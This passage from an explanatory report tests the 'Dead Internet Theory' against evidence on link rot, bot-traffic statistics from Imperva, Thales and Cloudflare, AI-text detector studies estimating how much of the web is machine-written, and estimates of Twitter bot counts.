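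Older pages were more likely to be gone, with 38% of those from 2013 missing, compared with about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. The true losses may be higher, because the researchers counted a page as missing only if its address failed or its server returned one of nine error codes. A page still counted as present if somebody had replaced its essay with an advert.

People who remember the web of 2013 are therefore right that a good deal of it has vanished. The loss began long before 2016 and can be explained without bots. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study from Old Dominion University that sampled 27.3 million addresses saved between 1996 and 2021 and found about 65% of them dead in 2023. Most had died within a few years of appearing. Link rot is also only the loss of old pages, so a web that loses a quarter of its pages can still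 grow if people add new ones faster.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine, checked Pew's general sample against its own collection and found copies of about half the dead pages. That proportion is inflated for recent years because the Wayback Machine had been importing pages from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample.

Chapekis and colleagues also followed 4.8 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and their results bear on the acquaintances who left without a goodbye. By mid-June, 18% of the tweets were no longer visible. In 60% of those cases, the owner had made the account private or deleted it, or Twitter had suspended it. Accounts therefore often vanish, and sometimes they come back, since 6% of the tweets disappeared and later reappeared.

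Some of the vanished accounts may well have been bots. More than half the tweets from accounts that still had Twitter's default profile picture went missing, and such accounts are easy to create in bulk. But a person new to Twitter might also keep the default picture and soon leave. The study did not distinguish bots from people, and its tweets are from 2023, so it shows only that disappearances are common enough to need no special explanation.

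### Threads that come back

The 2019 author's memory of identical 4chan threads returning year after year, replies included, is potentially the strongest evidence in the posts, but it is hard to check on 4chan itself.

On /pol/, new replies keep a thread on the board, and neglected threads drop off. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) explains that a thread then spends seven days in an archive before the site permanently deletes it. A user who thinks they have seen a thread before usually cannot look up the earlier one, so a mistaken memory is hard to correct.

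People on 4chan also repeat themselves on purpose. They repost saved pictures, paste in blocks of stock text, and start regular threads on the same subject with the same opening message. Someone who had seen one such thread in 2015 could easily have found another in 2016 with the same picture, the same first post and several of the same jokes, all posted by people. Repeated threads like these are not enough to support the claim, because the author said that the replies were the same too.

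Other people have kept copies that could settle the matter. For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), researchers began saving /pol/ on 30 June 2016. Their program checked the list of live threads every five minutes and saved the final version of each thread that had dropped off. It missed about 6% of threads, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* extended the collection to almost three and a half years, with 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts. Kilcher later trained his bots on this larger collection.

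That collection starts too late to include a thread from 2015, but the author said that the copies kept appearing in "2016 and beyond", so it should contain repeats. Public, volunteer-run archives such as 4plebs hold older threads from some boards. Copies made at the time are better evidence than a forum's own pages, which its owners can change. Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*, for example, alleges widespread falsification of users' posts on a science forum founded in 2001.

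A search would need to compare whole sequences of replies, after removing stock phrases. Suppose two threads have 20 replies each, and each reply independently has a one in ten chance of matching its counterpart by coincidence. The chance that all 20 match is then 1 in 10²⁰. The collection contains about 5.4 trillion pairs of threads, so comparing every pair should not produce a full match by coincidence. Real replies are not independent, since people often answer one joke with another they have seen before, but a long exact match would still be very hard to explain without copying.

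Nobody seems to have published such a search. If one found no matches, that would be strong evidence against the author's memory for the boards and years it covered. Many matches would show that somebody had been replaying old conversations on 4chan before language models worked well. The timing of the posts might then help show whether a program had done it, because a person pasting in 20 replies by hand would struggle to post them at regular intervals.

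## How much web traffic is automated

Companies that carry or protect web traffic regularly publish counts of automated requests, and supporters of the theory treat a figure above half as proof. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Fortune, 2026) calls bot dominance "a measurable fact". Sceptics reply that the figures measure the wrong thing. IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) jokes that it is too early to start testing whether online friends are robots.

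Both sides can accept that bots make a very large number of requests, but they disagree about whether a program that requests a page has replaced a person.

### How companies label a request

A browser or crawler that requests a page normally sends a line of text, called a user agent, that names the software. Google's crawler, for example, sends the name "Googlebot". Anyone can copy that name, so Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, checks it against the sender's network address or a cryptographic signature. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) calls bots that pass this check "verified".

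Many other bots pretend to be people, so companies look for signs of automation. A request from a rented server is suspicious because few people browse from one. A visitor is also suspicious if it opens hundreds of pages a minute or never runs the small programs built into a page. *Bot Traffic Report 2016*, from the security firm Imperva, combined technical details of each request with its address and the visitor's behaviour.

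Cloudflare turns such clues into a score. Its *Glossary* classes requests that score 1 to 29 as bot traffic and those that score 30 or more as human traffic. A doubtful request scoring 29 therefore adds as much to the bot total as an obvious bot request scoring 1.

Detection systems can mislabel bots as people and people as bots. Thales, the French company that now owns Imperva, found that 41% of malicious bot traffic in 2025 was presented as coming from the Chrome browser. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) also describes operators who send requests through ordinary home connections, so that the address looks like a customer's. Privacy tools that hide a person's address can make that person look like a bot. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found that detection systems misidentified real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%.

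These errors can matter when the total is close to half. If *s* is the true automated share, *m* the fraction of bot requests the software misses, and *f* the fraction of human requests it wrongly flags, then the reported share is *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*. If bots make 45% of requests, and the software catches them all but also flags 10% of human requests, the reported share is 50.5%. If the software also misses a fifth of bot requests, the reported share is 41.5%.

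The measured share of bot traffic can rise because requests are classified differently, even if the traffic itself hasn't changed. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests to Cloudflare jumped by about two percentage points, with rises on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) suggests that Cloudflare had started classifying more requests as automated, since bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour together.

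### Imperva's 2016 study and what came before it

Between August and November 2016, around the time the theory says the internet died, Imperva examined 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 randomly chosen websites on its network and classed 51.8% as automated. Bots had also been in the majority earlier. Smithsonian magazine's *The Majority of Web Traffic Comes From Robots* reports that they were narrowly ahead in 2012. Imperva's *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) put them at 61.5% in 2013 and 48.5% in 2015, while the absolute amount of both human and bot traffic kept growing. Because bots had already gained and lost a majority before 2016, a bot majority is poor evidence that the internet died.

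Some of the increase in 2016 may come from a change in the sample. The 2015 study left out websites with fewer than 10 human visitors a day, but the 2016 study included them, and on sites with 10 or fewer, bots made 93.3% of visits. Crawlers and attackers visit a site whether or not people do. A forum with 10 human visits and 140 bot visits a day has a bot share of 93.3%, but with 1,000 human visits, the same 140 bot visits would make up only about 12%. A forum's traffic could therefore become almost entirely automated because people left, even if bots had not driven them away.

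The most active bot in 2016 fetched web pages so that people could view them inside Facebook's mobile app, and it made 4.4% of all visits. Programs of this kind, which Imperva calls feed fetchers, made 12.2% of visits. If Imperva had counted those visits as human, the bot share would have been 39.6%.

### The yearly figures up to 2025

The 2026 report's chart of the previous decade gives 39% for 2016, not Imperva's earlier figure of 51.8%. The later series probably descends from reports by Distil Networks, another security firm, which Imperva bought in 2019. The *2015 Bad Bot Landscape Report* (2015) used traffic from Distil's own network, so the two series cover different websites. Comparing Imperva's 52% for 2016 with Thales's 53% for 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest that almost nothing changed.

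| Year | People | Harmless bots | Malicious bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 2017 | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| 2018 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 2019 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| 2020 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| 2021 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 2023 | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| 2024 | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| 2025 | 47% | 13% | 40% |

(Because of rounding, the figures for 2021 and 2023 add up to 101%.)

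The human share of web traffic rose in 2018 and 2019 in Thales's chart, although Thales describes human traffic as in "steady decline year on year". The share peaked in 2019, the year of the earliest known Dead Internet post, and has fallen every year since. All of the growth in the bot share since 2016 came from bots that Thales considers malicious, while the share of traffic from harmless bots, which include search engines and AI crawlers, fell by about a third.

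### Cloudflare's 57.5%

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". The split was 57.5% to 42.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. Prince had expected this to happen in 2027 and blamed the rapid growth of AI agents. Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* that Prince later dated the crossover to May.

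The figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. TechnologyChecker found in Cloudflare's public data that bots made 33.2% of all requests in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third. Both measurements can be right, because a person's browser also requests the pictures, fonts and scripts on a page, and many bots don't. If people open 43 pages and make 10 requests for each, while bots open 57 pages and make four requests for each, bots open 57% of the pages but make only 35% of the requests (228 of 658).

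Cloudflare's public chart used to cover all kinds of content, but it now shows HTML requests by default. Cloudflare (2026) announced a filter for content types on 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post. Bots' share of all requests rose from 30.4% to 33.2% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of around 30%. Comparing that figure with 57.5% could wrongly suggest that bots had nearly doubled their share in nine months.

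Cloudflare's own data also contradict the claim that this was the first time bots had made most of the HTML requests. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives Cloudflare's averages for 2025, when people made 43.5% of HTML requests and bots therefore made about 56.5%, only a point below Prince's figure. The human share had recovered to 47% by early December 2025, so the bot share did rise over the following six months.

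Other Cloudflare figures, such as 64%, can differ because they cover a different date or place. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) found that the bot share ranged from about 56% to 62% within a single week and was above 90% for traffic from Gibraltar. Affiverse (2026) read 66.6% for North America from the same chart on 17 June. Places with many data centres tend to have high bot shares, because bots run on servers. A similar figure can also describe the human share, since people made 64.5% of *all* requests in the third quarter of 2026.

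The companies that publish these numbers have something to sell. Thales offers its report on a page that advertises its bot protection. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026) reports that Prince wants AI companies to pay for the pages they take. Even Botcrawl, which objects in *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* that Cloudflare can see only part of the web, sells bot monitoring. This doesn't mean anyone invented the figures, and Cloudflare publishes the lower one too, but a company can choose which number to announce. Websites that pay for protection may also attract more attacks than others.

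### What the bots are doing

No company divides all traffic into one agreed set of categories, so figures for each kind of bot are shares of different totals.

In 2025, search crawlers made 40% of the requests from bots that Cloudflare had verified. Googlebot alone made 4.5% of all HTML requests, but it gathers pages for both Google's search engine and its AI models, so it is not purely a search crawler or an AI crawler.

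All the other AI bots together averaged 4.2% of HTML requests that year. Most AI crawling was for training models. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, put training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. However, TechnologyChecker found that Cloudflare later relabelled its past data, which raised training's share of AI crawling in August 2026 from 40% to 48% without any change in what the crawlers did.

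Scrapers copy particular information, such as an airline's fares, often every few minutes. Other bots guess passwords or flood a site with requests until it fails. Thales counts both harmful scraping and attacks as malicious traffic, the largest category in its data at 40% of all traffic. In one case, bots repeatedly triggered text messages from a health insurer's login system, costing the company about $300,000 in 20 days.

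Agent traffic is growing fastest. According to the security firm HUMAN Security, whose figures Osmonbekov reports, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80-fold. We can't work out the agents' share of traffic from this growth rate alone. If they had made one request in 10,000, an 80-fold rise would bring them to 0.8%. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) adds that 77% of agent traffic in 2025 went to product search pages, which suggests that many agents were shopping on someone's behalf.

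Cloudflare's records show more directly that people are behind some of these requests. Activity from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, follows a weekly pattern. It also fell between June and August 2025, when many students and office workers were on holiday, whereas a crawler collecting training data would not be expected to slow down then.

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which can browse and make purchases for their users, could raise the automated share of traffic without reducing the number of people who use the web. Suppose 100 people each open 10 pages a day and bots open another 1,000, so half the traffic is automated. If 20 of those people switch to agents that open 50 pages a day for each of them, the other 80 people open 800 pages while agents and bots open 2,000. The automated share rises to 71%, although all 100 people are still using the web,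 directly or through an agent.

### Whether bots have displaced people

A supporter of the lean version could reply that a website still loses a reader when an agent visits in that person's place. The person may never see the adverts, or read or write comments. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the categories that bots crawl most. They blame AI systems that answer questions without sending people to the source. This is a kind of displacement, although people left because they could use a chatbot instead, not because crawlers visited the sites.

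A rising bot share does not show that human traffic is falling, because the share can rise while human traffic grows, shrinks or stays the same. Absolute numbers are more useful. Belson reports that traffic to Cloudflare, excluding bots, grew by 19% during 2025. This is evidence against people abandoning the internet as a whole, though the figure may include undetected bots and does not distinguish a person reading a forum from one watching a film.

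A better test would track what people view instead of counting requests. Researchers could recruit a representative group, record what its members viewed over several years with their permission, and find out who or what had made it. If members spent less time each year on things other people had made and more on machine-made material, that would be evidence of displacement. If their habits stayed the same while bot traffic doubled, the extra bots would have cost website owners money without displacing the human-made material that members viewed.

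## How much text on the web is written by machines

The lean version of the theory is that machines write, or soon will write, most of the text online. Traffic figures can't test this because they include crawlers, which read pages but don't publish text. Researchers have to collect pages from different years and estimate how many were written by machines.

By 2026 machines were writing about half of new English-language articles, and roughly a quarter of the pages a crawler could reach contained text that a machine had written or edited. Supporters of the theory can cite the first figure, while sceptics can cite the second as evidence that people wrote most of the web without help. Both figures depend on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes.

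### How detectors work

Binoculars, a free detector of machine-written text, measures how predictable a passage is. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a high probability and "barometer" a very low one. People tend to choose unlikely words more often than machines do. Perplexity measures how unlikely the words of a text are on average. An article about barometers might have a high perplexity whoever wrote it, so Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how much two language models' predictions differ for the same passage. A low result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

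Pangram, a commercial detector, uses a language model that learned from labelled examples to sort texts into groups such as "human", "AI-edited" and "AI-generated". Its free version, Open Pangram, gives each text a score from 0 for human to 1 for AI, and users choose the threshold. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* counted any page that scored 0.2 or more as written with AI. A lower threshold would have caught more machine-written pages but also flagged more pages written by people.

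A detector's accuracy depends on its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, and its detection rate, the share of machine texts it flags. Both rates vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on English web pages from before ChatGPT. Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest pages and 1.3% of the longest, while Open Pangram wrongly flagged 3.7% of the shortest and 5.9% of the longest. On 258 texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Two researchers with different detectors could therefore get very different results for the same website.

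### Correcting for the errors

As with web traffic, the share that the software flags can differ from the true share. Statisticians work back from one to the other with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which rearranges the formula for the reported share of bot traffic:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

False positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4% of pages written by people. If it flags 50% of a collection, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, and the true share is (50 − 4) ÷ (95 − 4), or about 50.5%. If it flags 10%, the true share is (10 − 4) ÷ (95 − 4), or about 6.6%. Out of 1,000 pages, it would then catch 63 of the 66 that machines wrote and wrongly flag 37 of the 934 that people wrote, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.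 If it flagged 4% of a collection, the corrected share would be zero.

Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate on pages from before ChatGPT, since people presumably wrote nearly all of them. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on pages from 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021. They had set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the web pages in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

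Some of those old pages might really have contained machine-written text. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of them, and it flagged only two. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that an earlier version, Pangram v3, did not detect text from two of OpenAI's oldest models. If Pangram 4 has the same weakness, it could have missed early machine-written text. These counts are also not meant to include the output of older translation software, which already made up much of the web in some languages.

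The detection rate is harder to establish. Nobody has a list of web pages known to be machine-written, so researchers have to test detectors on texts they generate or collect for the purpose. Open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully AI-generated English texts in one set of tests, but only 72.5% after Visokay and colleagues removed a collection related to its training examples. It caught 36.3% of AI-generated texts in other languages. At that detection rate and a false positive rate of 4%, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of 18.6% rather than 6.6%.

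### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without judging any single text. Suppose the word "delve" appears in one in every 1,000 press releases written by people and 41 in every 1,000 written by a model. If it appears in 11 of the 1,000 releases from one month, a model wrote about a quarter of them, since a quarter of 41 plus three-quarters of one is 11. In practice, researchers combine many words because any one might become popular for some other reason.

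*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of text that language models had generated or substantially changed in four kinds of document. In corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire, the share peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On a rival service, PRNewswire, it levelled off at about 16%. It reached 17.7% in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by August 2024 and 13.7% in United Nations press releases by that autumn. In LinkedIn job advertisements it was only 3–4% overall, but roughly 5–10% among small firms. The method also gave a share of 1.5% for complaints written before ChatGPT's release, which is a rough indication of its false-positive rate.

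People in areas with fewer graduates used language models for their complaints slightly more than people elsewhere. A complaint written with a model's help, such as a letter about a bank charge, can still come from a real customer.

In all four kinds of document, growth slowed sharply in the second half of 2023. Liang and colleagues suggested that either most people willing to use a model were already doing so, or newer models had become harder to recognise. Later data make the second explanation plausible. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted 27 words and phrases that models favour, including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. These appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in the first half of 2024 and 26.0 times in the first half of 2026. Over the same two years, the frequency of em dashes, which models also favour, rose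 from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Tracking only the vocabulary would therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether AI writing was still spreading than tracking only the dashes.

### New articles and new pages

The best-known count of machine-written articles comes from the marketing firm Graphite. Its October 2025 study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, sampled 43,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and May 2025. The study split each article into sections of up to 500 words, ran the Surfer AI detector on them, and counted the article as AI-generated if more than half of it seemed to be. By this measure, AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024.

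The firm replaced this study in May 2026 with Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers 55,400 articles and averages the results of three detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The new estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average. Mostly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, so they no longer appear to have overtaken human-written ones in November 2024. The share then stayed close to half, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the fourth and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios covered the update under a less dramatic headline, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

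The correction formula hardly changes these figures. The three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of Graphite's machine-written test articles, so the formula lowers 49.9% to 49.6%. But the test articles were unedited output from three well-known models. If the detectors miss a fifth of the machine-written articles on the web, because people have revised them or used other models, the true share would be about 62%. The claim that machines write no more than half of the articles therefore depends on a detection rate that Graphite measured under easy conditions.

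Graphite also sampled a kind of page where AI writing is likely to be common. It included only articles with code that labels them as articles for search engines, and websites that depend on search traffic have good reason to add that code. The sample would leave out most shop pages, forum threads and personal home pages.

Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, used its own detector to check new web pages of all kinds for AI-generated text. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports that the detector found some on 74.2% of the English-language pages the company's crawler discovered in April 2025. It classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-generated. Law's breakdown implies that fewer than 39% of pages had more than 40% AI-generated text. Machines therefore did not write most of the text on most of these pages, although the title could easily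 give that impression.

The 74.2% may also be too high, because a page counts if any part looks machine-written. Suppose a detector checks each paragraph separately and wrongly flags 4% of those written by humans. If the errors are independent, a page with 20 human paragraphs has a 56% chance of at least one false flag. Ahrefs was about to offer its detector to customers, but Law does not give its error rate or any results for pages from before ChatGPT. If the detector also found AI text on half the pages from 2019, the 2025 figure would be much weaker evidence of AI writing.

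For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, Dolezal and colleagues aimed to sample 10,000 web addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved that month, with only one from each website. They ran Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph of each English page if it had at least 100 words. The share that Pangram classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release to roughly 35% by the first half of 2025.

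This is probably the clearest measurement of the change the lean version predicts, because the samples begin just before ChatGPT's release and the share rises only after it. The near-zero starting point also suggests the detector produced few false positives. However, the Archive may first save a page long after its publication. An essay from 2015 that the Archive first saved in 2025 would count as new, so the true share among newly published pages could be higher.

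### Everything still online

Most web pages available on any given day are not new. For the Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on them. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center cautions that only 10–15% of pages include a publication date in their code. The 35% figure is therefore based on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages, which may not be typical of the rest.

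These figures are not corrected for detection errors. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed machine-written pages at the rate that Visokay and colleagues measured, the 35% would rise to about 48%, close to Graphite's figure for new articles. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both use Common Crawl and Pangram, and dated pages are often articles.

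Visokay and colleagues produced the most thorough estimate, from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Their statistical model combined the results of two detectors with the detectors' measured error rates, which it allowed to vary with a page's language, length and type of site. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

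The researchers' interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it doesn't account for every way the model could be wrong. Their estimate for other languages applies a single detection rate to all of them, measured on text from models that were current in 2023. Binoculars was of little use on real web pages because, by the model's estimate, it flagged machine-written pages hardly more often than human ones. Most of the evidence therefore came from Open Pangram.

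AI text is more common on websites with fewer links from other sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many others linked to them, giving more weight to links from sites that were themselves widely linked. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The share was 27.5% in the bottom group, which contains 90% of sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

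Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This growth doesn't necessarily contradict Graphite's plateau, because the share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new articles has levelled off, as new pages join the old ones. Suppose a website has 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-written, and adds 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written. The machine-written share goes from 10% to 16.7% after one year, 21.4% after two and 25% after three.

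The yearly increases shrink in this example, but those that Visokay and colleagues measured grew, so something else must have changed too. Shop pages and small business sites may have started catching up with articles, owners may have rewritten old pages with AI, or people may simply have published more. Graphite counted only articles, so its plateau and the faster growth across the whole web could both be real.

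### Newspapers and Wikipedia

Machine-written text is less common on sites where somebody checks what is published. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Jenna Russell and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, an AI detector, to test 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. About 9% appeared to be partly or fully AI-generated, mostly in smaller, local papers and on subjects such as technology and the weather. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces, where readers would expect a person's own views, were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text.

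Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any use of AI to readers. The writers may have hidden it, or some of the flags may have been wrong. If about 9% of all the articles used AI, even a 1% false positive rate would make roughly one flag in ten a mistake.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to examine 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged up to 5% of them for significant AI-generated content. They were set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, so at least four-fifths of the flags were probably correct. The 5% figure covers only new articles from a single month, and most of Wikipedia is older. It is also more than two years old, and editors have since had much better models.

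### Why the figures differ

Published estimates range from 2.5% to 74.2%, and both figures come from the same Ahrefs study. The estimates differ mostly because of what the researchers chose to count.

| Study | Texts counted | Date | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New English pages, one per site | April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |
| Law | The same pages | April 2025 | Entirely AI | 2.5% |
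| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | First half of 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
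| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| Liang and colleagues | Newswire press releases | September 2024 | Generated or substantially changed by a model | 23.8% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | Partly or fully AI | About 9% |
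| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles | August 2024 | Significant AI content | Up to 5% |

The age of the pages greatly affects the estimate. Bestvater and colleagues got 35% for recent dated pages and 10% for pages of every age, using the same detector, archive and month. The definition of AI text matters just as much, as Law's two figures show. Some of these totals include human articles that a model has edited, but Graphite's includes them only if the detectors classify most of the text as AI-written.

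Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give large sites. For example, a web might consist of one content farm with 10,000 machine-written pages and 99 personal sites with one human-written page each. A study that takes one page per site would find that 1% of pages are machine-written, while a study that samples pages at random would find about 99%. Law and Dolezal's team both took one page per site, so their samples give a content farm no more weight than a personal blog.

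Most of these studies leave out short pages because detectors work badly on them, which tends to raise the estimate. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, but on only 15.2% of those with fewer than 150.

The 10% from Bestvater and colleagues and the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues are the hardest figures to reconcile, since both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, a month apart. Correcting the 10% for false positives and missed pages would raise it only to about 12.6%. The choice of pages probably explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left only 58% of the pages in the archive. If English pages passed at the same rate and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all English pages.

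The two teams' estimates still differ. The teams used different thresholds and prepared the text differently, and either choice could change how many pages the detector flagged. Running both methods on the same pages would test this. Until then, the machine-written share of the English web in mid-2026 could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to a third, depending partly on whether nearly empty pages count.

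Most of the recent studies also rely on one company's technology. The studies by Dolezal, Bestvater, Visokay and Russell and their colleagues all used a version of Pangram, and some of the researchers on the newspaper study work for the company. All four studies could therefore miss the same types of machine writing. Graphite's results offer some reassurance because Copyleaks and GPTZero showed a similar trend, but detectors from different companies can still miss the same texts.

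### The 99% and 90% forecasts

Timothy Shoup forecast that if GPT-3 "gets loose", machines would generate 99% or more of online content by 2025 to 2030. The earliest of those dates has passed. OpenAI never released GPT-3 for anyone to copy, but more capable models are now free to download, so it would be unfair to believers to dismiss the forecast because GPT-3 itself wasn't released.

The other popular forecast is that AI will generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes it to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and presents it alongside Graphite's count of articles. An article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists the report as *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*. Because the report is about fabricated images, audio and video, "online content" may have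 meant much more than text, which makes the forecast harder to compare with counts of articles.

With 2026 almost over, none of these studies has found that close to 90% of web pages are machine-written. Law's figure of 74.2% is the closest, but it includes pages that people wrote almost entirely themselves. The share may have risen since that figure was measured in April 2025. Graphite's figure for new articles has stayed near half for more than a year. These samples mostly leave out social media posts, private messages and video, so the share there could be higher.

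The forecasts look even less likely when applied to everything already online. In the August 2026 estimate by Visokay and colleagues, 24 of every 100 pages contained AI text and 76 did not. The share with AI text would reach 90% if 660 machine-written pages were added to those 100 and people added none of their own. Reaching 99% would take 7,500 machine-written pages.

A bare majority is much more plausible. If the share of all pages kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would pass half in late 2029 and reach about 60% at the end of 2030, the last year of Shoup's forecast. Among English-only pages, the share was rising by 10.8 points a year and would pass half in early 2028. These projections assume a constant rate, but the rate has already changed once since ChatGPT's release. They also count machine-edited pages along with machine-generated ones, so people could still have written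 much of the text on those pages.

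## Automated accounts on social media and what people see

Counts of web pages mostly leave out social media, where people are most likely to meet strangers and wonder whether they are real people. Testing the theory on social media means finding out how many accounts are automated and how much of people's attention goes to machine-made material.

### Estimates for Twitter and their errors

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues made the best-known estimate, that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They trained software on accounts that people had sorted into humans and bots, then ran it on nearly 14 million English-speaking accounts. They gave a range because they tried several mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots. Bots that behave much like people get lower bot scores, so catching them requires a lower cut-off, which also classifies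 more accounts as bots.

For years Twitter gave investors a much smaller figure, saying that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its users. Elon Musk disputed this in 2022 while trying to back out of buying the company. Both estimates could have been roughly right, because they described different groups. Varol and colleagues included only accounts that had posted at least 90 times in three months. By 2022 Twitter was counting everyone who logged in on a given day and could see adverts, including the many people who read without posting.

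Suppose 1,000 people and 50 bots use a platform each day. All the bots post regularly, but only 400 of the people do. Bots then make up 11% of the accounts that post regularly (50 of 450), but just under 5% of the accounts used each day (50 of 1,050).

Twitter was also counting spam accounts rather than automated ones. A bot that posts earthquake warnings breaks no rule, so Twitter would not count it as spam, but Varol and colleagues would count it as a bot. Twitter's reviewers could see private details such as network addresses and phone numbers, while outside researchers had to judge accounts by public information.

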